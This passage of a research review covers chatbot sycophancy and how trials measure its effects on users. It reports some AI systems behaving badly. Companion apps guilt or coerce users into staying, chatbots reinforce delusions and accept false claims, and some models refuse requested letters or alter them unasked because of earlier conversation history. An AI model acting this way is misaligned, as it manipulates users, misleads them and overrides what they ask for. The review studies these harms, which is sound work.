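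Of the people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who saw sets that fitted their guess. People who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 did no better, at 5.9%. The rate was 11.8% with a version told only to be enthusiastic, but that version could choose its own examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Uneven dropout also weakens the results on confidence, since 16.1% of the random-sets group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

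*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports consistent results from three experiments with 3,285 people. Sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme by presenting one-sided facts, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. If this holds more widely, developers could remove much of the distortion by changing which facts their chatbots present, without making the chatbots cold.

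A factorial design can test several components on the same participants, but testing whether the components interact takes many more people. Detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 785 people in two equal groups. In a two-by-two design, the same 785 people can be used to test both agreement and praise, because each component is present for half of them. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which uses only half the participants. Its standard error is twice that of a single component's effect, so detecting an interaction of 0.20 takes four times as many people, or about 3,140. Each further component doubles the number of versions, and researchers have to check every version for every component. Some combinations are also hard to produce with prompts, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues changed the model's activations instead.

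### Harms too rare for an ordinary trial

All these experiments measured outcomes that nearly everyone has to some degree, such as trust or loneliness. A psychotic episode is different because most people will never have one. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of one version comes to serious harm during a trial, and 2 in 10,000 users of another. With p₁ and p₂ for these rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

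n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Putting in the rates gives 7.84 × 0.00029995 / 0.00000001, or about 235,000 people per group and 470,000 in all. At the $110 that Guingrich and Graziano paid each person who completed their study, payments to participants alone would come to about $52 million. The experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim, Fang, Guingrich and their colleagues described here had fewer than 7,000 participants in total. Even at the higher rate, researchers would expect only one or two cases among 7,000 people, so the absence of such harm in these trials is not reassuring.

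Recruiting people at higher risk would make the trial much smaller. If the rates of serious harm were 1% and 2%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. But whichever population the researchers choose, the trial has to produce about 23 more cases of serious harm in one group than in the other, and if the version is dangerous, those extra cases are, on average, people who would otherwise have been well.

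### Experiments inside companies

Companies are in a much better position to run trials this large. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's audience at a billion people a week by 2026, and 470,000 is less than 0.05% of that. A company can assign users to versions without recruiting or paying anyone, and it can follow them for months in ordinary use. It could also run factorial designs with enough people to detect interactions.

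Measuring the outcome is harder. A company's logs record messages, ratings and return visits, but not whether someone has stopped sleeping or gone into hospital. To find out, the company would have to survey users or, with their consent, link their accounts to health records. If it relied on the data it already has, it might choose the wrong version. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the version that impaired their judgement, and Naveed and Fain found that users were less satisfied with the version that kept to accurate answers under pressure. Approval does not always rise with sycophancy, though, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite having tested it on users first.

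Outsiders would also need to see the results. The trial by Fang and colleagues, which had four OpenAI researchers among its eleven authors, shows that a company and a university can work together. But a company could mislead outsiders by publishing only the experiments it likes, so registering experiments in advance matters at least as much here as in academic trials.

Consent is another difficulty. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, and afterwards told participants in the live chats that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance. People in a product experiment may never learn they were in one. That is tolerable when a company is testing the colour of a button, but much less so when it is testing a behaviour it suspects of causing psychosis.

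Ordinary chatbots are already sycophantic, so a company can avoid adding to the risk by running the trial in the opposite direction. One group would keep the current product and the other would get a less sycophantic version. The calculation is the same, but the difference of 23 cases between the groups is now the number that the new version prevented. Such a trial could include vulnerable users, whom it would be unethical to assign to a more sycophantic chatbot, provided that an independent board monitored the results and could end the trial early. The company would still have to justify leaving anyone with the current product once it had good reason to think that the new one was safer.

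## Harms that come from product design

Developers who want their chatbot to do less harm can retrain the model or change the product around it, such as the instructions, memory or notifications. To choose the right fix, they need to know how much of the harm comes from the model, how much from the product, and how much from the combination.

### Swapping the model and the product

The most direct test is to put the same model in a different product, then put a different model in the same product. Suppose auditors simulate conversations with vulnerable users and count how many contain a harmful reply. These are invented results for two models, each in a plain assistant and in a companion app:

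| | Plain assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% |
| Model B | 4% | 16% |

In the plain assistant, model B's rate is 2 points higher than model A's, which is a model effect. With model A, the companion app's rate is 4 points higher than the assistant's, which is a product effect. If these effects simply added to model A's 2% rate in the assistant, model B in the companion app would have a rate of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8%. The actual rate is 16%. The other 8 points are an interaction, meaning that the app raises model B's rate by more than it raises model A's.

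An investigator who looked only at the harmful combination and the two possible repairs would miss this. Replacing the model cuts the rate from 16% to 6%, and replacing the app cuts it to 4%. These reductions of 10 and 12 points add up to 22, more than the original 16, because either repair removes the interaction and the sum counts it twice. The investigator needs the fourth cell, model A in the plain assistant, to see the overlap. This could matter in design-defect lawsuits if different companies made the model and the app, because each could argue that a change by the other would have prevented most of the harm.

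In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets developers send text to a model without going through the consumer app. Each of the four combinations had 14 conversations of 20 turns, in which another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants graded the replies for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and reinforcing delusions.

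On the website, ChatGPT-4o scored three times as high as ChatGPT-5 for harmful behaviour. Compared with their website scores, ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high through the API, while ChatGPT-5 scored somewhat lower. The consumer product therefore seems to have made the older model safer and the newer one slightly less safe. ChatGPT-4o also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API.

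This reading depends on Kirgis and colleagues' stated assumption, based on OpenAI's documentation, that the website and the API ran the same weights. If the weights differed, some of the apparent product effect is a model effect. They also found that the behaviour of one API model reversed between tests two months apart, so auditors need to run all four cells at about the same time.

The assumption fails in *Not the Same Protector*, in which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the same account of an injury in a fight, through the API and through the text and voice modes of the consumer apps. None of the 120 API replies asked whether the user was safe, but 28 of 30 replies in one chatbot's text app did. Every API and text app reply told the user to get medical care, compared with only 81 of the 120 voice replies. However, the API and the app ran different models for Gemini, GPT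 and Grok, so the differences between their API and app replies can't be attributed to the product.

Even so, these results suggest that safety tests may not show how a chatbot behaves for its users, because researchers usually run the tests through the API, which is cheaper and easier to automate. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found the same problem in ordinary tests of ability, using identical prompts sent to seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface.

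### System prompts and personas

A system prompt can tell a chatbot to act as a devoted partner, stay in character or never contradict the user. There is good evidence that a system prompt alone can affect people, since the two versions in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues differed only in their instructions.

A chatbot's persona may affect its harmfulness less than the persona's name suggests. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested deployed chatbots through their public interfaces between May and July 2026, using simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Three of the eight set-ups were Character.AI characters that ran the same model. At least five instances of harmful behaviour occurred in 85.0% of conversations with "Best Friend", 86.7% with "Bully Cheerleader" and 92.5% with "Therapist". If the persona were the main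 cause, one would expect the bully to do much worse than the friend, and the therapist to do best. The similar rates suggest a shared cause, which could be the model, the app's instructions or both.

### Memory and conversation history

Memory can turn one bad reply into a lasting problem. If an app stores a note that the man with the headlines "receives instructions through the news", his next chat starts with the delusion as background information. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases like this, where an assistant saves a claim it accepted from the user and a later chat relies on the note without access to the original conversation.

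In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how context affects sycophancy, using two weeks of real chats from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile summarizing that history. The changes here are in percentage points.

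| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short summary raised sycophancy far more than the complete chats did. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. A developer might therefore reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, without deleting users' saved memories. Adding unrelated conversations of the same length as the complete chats also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect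 did not depend on information about the user.

Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't expose their memory features through the API, but other research also suggests that summarising contributes to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when models read the earlier chats themselves. A substantial part of the increase came from the step that extracts the memories. Perhaps a summary keeps what the user believed and drops the reasons for doubting it. However, more sycophantic replies do not necessarily mean worse outcomes, and the memory arm of the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues found mostly null effects on users.

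History with a user can also make an assistant too reluctant to follow them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant, without permission, lets the picture of a user it has built up from earlier exchanges override what that user now asks for. Sycophancy, by contrast, gives too much weight to what the user says today.

In one of Yang's experiments, six models each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for text that reversed his position, such as a letter offering Alex the job back after he had defended the removal. Across three kinds of conversation history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested text in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no history, they complied all 130 times,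 so the refusals came from the earlier conversation rather than the request itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 44 of the 45 texts, but that count overstates its compliance because it made unrequested changes to 29 of them, mostly by adding apologies or conciliatory language.

Yang then tested the effect on 360 people, using a scripted assistant. Participants wrote a letter with it in support of an investment, later decided to withdraw, and asked it for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave one group of 60 a letter that only suspended the investment. Of those 60 people, 45 sent it, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The group rated the assistant no pushier than other participants rated one that complied. Participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves, which probably made the mistake more likely.

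The histories in these experiments were all within a single conversation, so we don't yet know whether memory across sessions has the same effect. If it does, a man who has begun to doubt his hidden codes might have a chatbot that still treats them as real. But memory could also protect him, since a chatbot that remembers his wish to stay on his medication has a reason to question a sudden request for help stopping it.

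### Farewells, session length and notifications

Companies that earn money from subscriptions or advertising have a reason to keep people chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Simulated users chatted briefly with six apps and then announced that they were leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or a character grabbing the user's arm. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

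The audit doesn't show whether the manipulation came from the models' training or from the apps' instructions, but the experiments that followed kept the model constant. In one, 1,161 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and received a reply that the researchers had written. When the reply was a neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds.

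Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to answer the more coercive ones. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. In a separate experiment, people who read the exchanges said the needy and coercive messages would make them more likely to abandon the app, but "one more thing" had no such effect. A company that tested these messages on its users would therefore find that the most effective one was also among the least likely to drive them away.

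An extra minute and a half is not a serious harm. It could become one if it happened every night and made the user lose sleep, but De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone long enough to find out.

Long sessions might do harm by crowding out sleep and time with other people, or because the chatbot's behaviour changes as the conversation goes on. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, its referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth of 20 turns. But De Freitas and colleagues found that the "one more thing" message was no better at keeping users in a chat after 15 minutes than after 5. Differences in use over weeks are harder to interpret because people choose how long to chat, as they did in the trial of text and voice by MIT and OpenAI. A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning users to a session limit or a reminder to take a break.

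Notifications can restart a conversation that the user had managed to end. If a chatbot messaged the man with the headlines at two in the morning to ask about that day's code, the message could do more damage than any single reply. The audits of companion apps and of ChatGPT could not detect this because the simulated user always opened the conversation. A company could also easily test this by switching off notifications for a random half of its users and comparing how late the two groups chat and how well they sleep.

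### Crisis responses and age checks

An app can respond to a user in crisis with text the model generates, or through a separate system that detects danger and displays a helpline. Each can miss the danger, or detect it but respond badly.

The audit by Liao and colleagues found both failures. It covered 960 conversations of 20 turns each, half with users who had suicidal thoughts and half with users who were planning suicide. At least five instances of harmful behaviour occurred in 76.7% of conversations with Replika and 82.5% with Grok 4.3, compared with 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, so recognising the risk was not enough to prevent harmful behaviour. Companion apps scored 5.4% for coverage of crisis referrals, while the general chatbots scored 82.9%.

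Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' harm structural, but they acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of system prompts, training and product design. The apps differ from Claude and GPT in both model and product, so the audit cannot show which difference caused the harm. Grok, a general chatbot, did about as badly as the companion apps, which also counts against blaming companion design alone. GPT-5.4 judged all the conversations and might have favoured its successor, but the gaps are probably too large for that to explain them.

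More referrals are not necessarily better for users. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden other people. The more severe their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. These preferences don't show what keeps people safe, but a helpline message that ends the conversation could drive away the people it is meant for. A trial of different crisis messages would need to measure both whether the message appeared and whether users contacted anyone.

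An app without an effective age check may give a child a companion designed for adults. In the conversations with simulated teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, companion apps averaged 10.6 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation and general chatbots averaged 4.2. These figures describe what happens once a teenager is in the chat. To measure the effect of an age check, researchers would have to find out how many children it keeps out and where those children go instead.

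### What activations can show about a product

System prompts, memories and past messages reach the model as text, so they change its activations. Researchers can therefore use internal evidence to study these parts of a product, and perhaps to warn product designers.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built such a warning for people who write their own system prompts. They found directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. When a user writes a prompt, the interface takes the activations a at its last token and measures how far they point along a trait's direction b:

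s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The score is calculated with the same multiplication used earlier for the man's message, then divided by the length of the direction. With the activations (1, 2) and the direction (2, 1), the score is 4/√5, or about 1.8. The interface rescales the scores and displays them as a chart before the user exchanges any messages with the chatbot. Reading the chart is faster than running dozens of test conversations for every change to the prompt.

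To check the scores, the researchers had another model write prompts that called for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, a little over half for sycophancy, and 34% for making things up. This check shows that the scores follow the wording of the prompt, but not that they predict the chatbot's replies, which is what a designer needs to know.

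In an experiment, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support, and about half of them saw the chart. The chart did not measurably improve their choices. Both groups revised their prompts about equally often, ended up with chatbots that had similar trait scores, and were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more (5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but this was the only significant difference among ten comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it is a little worrying, because the chart raised trust without making the chatbots measurably better.

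Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits and underestimated sycophancy in particular. However, they compared participants' predictions with the internal scores, not with the chatbot's replies, so some of the apparent misjudgments may be errors in the scores. The task was also easy, and participants had only ten minutes to learn from the chart. A fairer test would be to ask people to avoid a specific danger and then measure whether their chatbots avoided it.

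The interface could not detect a missing age check, however much it was improved. If a thirteen-year-old and an adult type the same question into an app that never asks their age, the model receives the same text and its activations are identical. They would also be identical if the app checked ages at sign-up but didn't pass the result to the model. A probe might guess from a child's writing that the user is young, but that would not show whether the app had tried to keep children out. An auditor can find out by trying to register with a thirteen-year-old's date of birth.

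## A trial that set the dose by changing the model's activations

Trials that set a chatbot's behaviour with a prompt usually compare two or three versions. They can show that a behaviour affects people, but a developer also needs to know how much of it is too much. To find out, Kirk and colleagues changed the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to steer it to five levels of one behaviour. They randomly assigned people to the levels and measured the effects on them as in any other trial.

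The behaviour studied was relationship-seeking. It includes humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and conduct that builds a relationship, such as sharing more "personal" details over time and showing interest in the user.

### Training a vector on pairs of replies

The simplest way to get a steering vector is subtraction, as in the example of the man with the headlines. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this can fail because the activations come from text the model was given, which may be unlike anything it would write. In one test, they asked a small Llama model whether to keep a discovery of buried gold secret, supplied the greedy answer, and added a "wealth-seeking" vector made by subtraction. The model went on to recommend honesty. They proposed instead training the vector directly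 on how probable it makes different replies.

To apply this method, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. For a user who has just finished a thesis, an invented pair might be "I'm so proud of you, I remember how nervous I was about mine!" and "Congratulations. Do you need help with the formatting?" Another model screened the cases for quality and kept 89%. Splitting the longer conversations at each turn gave 16,141 examples, of which the researchers held back 245 for testing.

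The vector v starts at zero, and the model's own weights never change. Let W be the warm reply in a pair, C the cool one, h the activations at the chosen layer, and P the probability that the model gives a reply. The training procedure picks d at random as +1 or −1 and adjusts v to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( dβ [ log( P(W | h + dv) / P(W | h) ) − log( P(C | h + dv) / P(C | h) ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original. When training starts, v changes nothing, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training, adding v makes the warm reply 20 times as probable and the cool reply one twentieth as probable. The logarithms are then about 3 and −3. Multiplying their difference, 6, by β gives 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44.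 When d is −1, the loss falls if *subtracting* v makes the cool reply more probable, so the same vector can make the model warmer when added and cooler when subtracted.

The researchers trained vectors at nine layers of the 70-billion-parameter model and seven layers of a smaller one, and saved each after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data. GPT-4o then scored the steered replies for relationship-seeking and, because steering can make a model ramble, for coherence. The researchers chose a vector at layer 31 of the larger model, giving equal weight to control over the behaviour and to coherence.

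Before the trial, the researchers checked the doses in a calibration study with 297 people. Relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with the multiplier λ, and coherence showed no significant trend. Without this check, similar user responses at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 would be hard to interpret, because the chatbot itself might have barely changed between the two doses.

### Five doses over four weeks

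The main trial randomly assigned 2,026 UK adults to a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

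The main analysis compared the two positive doses with the two negative ones. In this table, the first six outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100 and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeable | +7.4 | Gap shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the gap |
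| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | −0.02 (not significant) | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health | +0.05 (not significant) | Measured only at the start and end |

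Appeal and most signs of attachment peaked at moderate doses of warmth, near λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed this peak and could have led a developer to underestimate the effect of a mildly warm chatbot. The true peak could lie some way to either side of 0.5, because the trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

People also found the warm versions less engaging over time, with ratings falling by 0.17 points per session. Ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the reason the gap between them narrowed was that people got used to a more businesslike chatbot. Companies that choose a version by asking users after one conversation would overestimate how much people will like the warmer one a month later.

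Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. They interpret this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. However, most of the rise came in the final week of the study, so it may reflect people's coming loss of access more than a steady build-up of attachment.

The researchers also offered people the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% did so, compared with 28% after a single conversation. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cool versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one. The researchers suspect these people were curious about how it would respond.

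The null results on health are more informative than most because the 95% confidence intervals exclude an average difference of more than about 0.13 standard deviations in either direction. The smaller Replika trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.20. Warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but that benefit also shrank over the month. These results don't rule out harm to a few vulnerable people, or to people who chat for hours rather than minutes.

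People assigned to emotional conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had chatted only once, whereas the politics group's was better. Talking about feelings may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm, although this interpretation relies on the comparison between trials.

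### The number needed to harm

Averages don't show how many people are affected, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends. They classed 23.4% of participants as having a "dependency" profile, meaning that their liking for the chatbot fell while their sadness at the end of conversations rose.

They reported the effect of warmth on this profile as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to have the outcome:

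number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

If 26 in 100 people develop the profile with a warm chatbot and 21 in 100 do with a cool one, the difference is 5 percentage points and the number needed to harm is 20 (1 divided by 0.05). A smaller number means a larger effect. The trial found one additional person with the profile for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Another version of the paper gives the number as 20, a difference of 5 percentage points.

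The number depends heavily on the comparison. In the version that gives 20, it falls to 12 when a warm chatbot used for emotional conversations is compared with a cool one used for politics. The number also doesn't show how common the profile is without the exposure. If 26% of people have the profile with a warm chatbot and 21% have it with a cool one, about four fifths of those who have it with the warm chatbot would be expected to have it with the cool one too.

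"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, which found that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan describes problematic use as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. The dependency profile measures none of these. It also depends only on the direction of the two trends, so someone whose ratings barely moved can qualify. An analysis that also used the size of the trends had a result in the same direction, but the profile is still not a diagnosis.

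### What steering added

A trial with five carefully written prompts could have measured the same outcomes. Kirk and colleagues chose steering because it offered finer control of the dose and they expected it to be harder for users to undo.

To test the first advantage, they compared their steered Llama with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they prompted to show matching levels of relationship-seeking. An automated judge scored the replies on a ten-point scale. For each unit of intensity, the score rose by 2.39 points with steering, 0.78 with prompts to GPT-4o and 1.83 with prompts to Claude. Steering therefore covered a wider range of behaviour, and because λ can take any value, researchers can divide that range as finely as they like. However, steering reduced coherence by about 0.2 points. The comparison also changed both the model and the method, so prompting Llama at the same five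 levels would have shown more clearly how much of the advantage came from steering.

The evidence for the second advantage is stronger. Participants in a month-long trial will sometimes ask a cold chatbot to be friendlier, and if it complies, they no longer get the treatment they were assigned. In simulated conversations, requests to be less relationship-seeking lowered the prompted models' scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which nearly erased the treatment. When Llama was steered at λ = 1.5 or −1.5, its scores changed by less than 0.25 points, whether users asked it to be more or less relationship-seeking. Without steering, Llama's scores changed by 4.2 points, so the stability came from the steering vector.

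The test used stronger steering than any dose in the trial, so steering at λ = 0.5 may have been easier to override. The middle group, at λ = 0, had no protection against being overridden. Partly for this reason, the researchers' main analysis compared positive doses with negative ones, although a developer would probably care more about how each dose compared with the ordinary model.

### An experimental tool without an explanation

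Making Llama warm by adding a vector does not show why other chatbots are warm, or even why Llama is warm when nobody steers it, because the warmth in those cases may have other causes.

To relate their doses to existing chatbots, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama at a λ of just under 0.3. That is closer to 0.5, where attachment peaked, than to the coldest or warmest doses. But the comparison used only text, so a commercial model could match the steered Llama's score without having any corresponding direction in its activations.

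The vector need not be the one Llama itself uses either, since the training procedure accepts any vector that shifts the probabilities of the replies in the right way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many vectors will do this equally well. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output. If v₀ is a vector that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then:

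J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Suppose the later layers in the earlier two-number example use only the first number. The vectors (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −5) would then have the same effect on the reply, so no test of the replies could reveal which one the model uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two small open models with vectors for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed how strongly the replies showed the trait by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in one model and 0.13 in the other. Vectors from two different methods also had similar effects, even when they pointed in quite different directions. But the effects would also be similar if neither vector did much, so the algebra is more convincing than the experiments. The algebra is itself an approximation that works best for weak steering.

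Users see only the text, so the trial's findings about people hold no matter which vector Llama itself uses. But which one it uses matters for fixing models. A developer cannot assume that subtracting a similar vector from another model will make it less relationship-seeking, or that the vector is evidence of a flaw in that model's training. To support claims like these, researchers would need to find a direction that is active when the commercial model is warm without being steered, remove it, and see the warmth disappear.

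### Whether the vector changed only one behaviour

Steering with the vector changed several behaviours at once, as prompts also tend to do, so it was not a cleaner treatment in that respect. When Kirk and colleagues ran standard benchmarks at different doses, the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5.

The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1. If sycophancy rose evenly, about 34 of the 52 points would fall within it. People with warmer chatbots therefore probably got noticeably more sycophantic ones too, and either behaviour could have made them feel understood or sad to leave. The researchers had chosen the vector partly for what they called selectivity, which they measured by whether the replies stayed coherent. A vector could pass that test and still change sycophancy a great deal.

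Sycophancy kept rising with the dose, while appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate dose. If sycophancy alone had caused the attachment, and more of it always had more effect, attachment should have been strongest at λ = 1. Something else must have put people off at the highest dose, perhaps the claims of lived experience. But sycophancy could still account for much of the rise up to λ = 0.5.

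The link between warmth and sycophancy also appears without this vector. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found it by training models instead of editing their activations. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on the rewritten replies and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

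On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, often because the warm models agreed with the user. The rewritten replies were supposed to contain the same facts, so the change in style had apparently made the models less accurate.

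Several controls support this interpretation. Three of the models were also trained on a cold rewriting of the same conversations and did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone did not cause the problem. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. A system prompt asking models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate, and they suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might avoid the problem.

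In the checks on the steering vector, Llama's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed between 80.2% and 82.0% across the trial's range of doses. This is weak evidence that the warm chatbots in the trial were as accurate as the cool ones. Four of the five models trained for warmth also did about as well on MMLU as before, but they made more mistakes when they answered questions in their own words, especially for users who were sad or mistaken.

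Changing a model's activations, rather than its training or prompts, does not automatically separate warmth from sycophancy. In *The geometry of yes*, steering two other open models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, towards positive emotions made both more sycophantic. A future trial could isolate the effect of warmth by adding a second vector that holds sycophancy steady while the first raises warmth. Researchers would have to check the replies to confirm that sycophancy stayed steady at every dose, and for each kind of sycophancy that might matter to users.

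## Separating kinds of sycophancy inside the model

A second vector could hold sycophancy steady only if sycophancy were a single thing inside the model. If flattery and false agreement have different causes, removing one may not remove the other. Researchers have looked for separate causes in models' activations, although some of the divisions between kinds of sycophancy were already visible in the text.

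### What the word covers

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) and concluded that researchers use "sycophancy" for a fragmented set of behaviours. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), their taxonomy classifies sycophancy by whether the chatbot favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or by implication. The studies of models' internals use narrower categories, shown here with invented replies.

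| Kind | What the chatbot does | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | Repeats a user's false claim, although it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer | "Yes, 18 − 12 is 5." |
| Genuine agreement | Repeats a user's true claim | "Yes, 18 − 12 is 6." |
| Sycophantic praise | Flatters the user, who may be right or wrong | "What a superb question! It's 6." |
| Factual sycophancy | Corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user insists | "Sorry, you're right. Sydney is the capital of Australia." |
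| Opinion sycophancy | Starts out neutral, then adopts the user's opinion | "You've persuaded me. Cats are better than dogs." |
| Social sycophancy | Protects the user's self-image, for example by validating feelings or accepting a one-sided account | "You had every right to skip your sister's wedding." |

The categories overlap. Factual sycophancy, for instance, is sycophantic agreement that appears under pressure.

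Researchers found some of these divisions without looking inside a model. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people across three samples read conversations and rated the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The researchers used these ratings to divide the scale into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one sample, correlations between the three ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so readers could find a chatbot agreeable without finding it equally obsequious.

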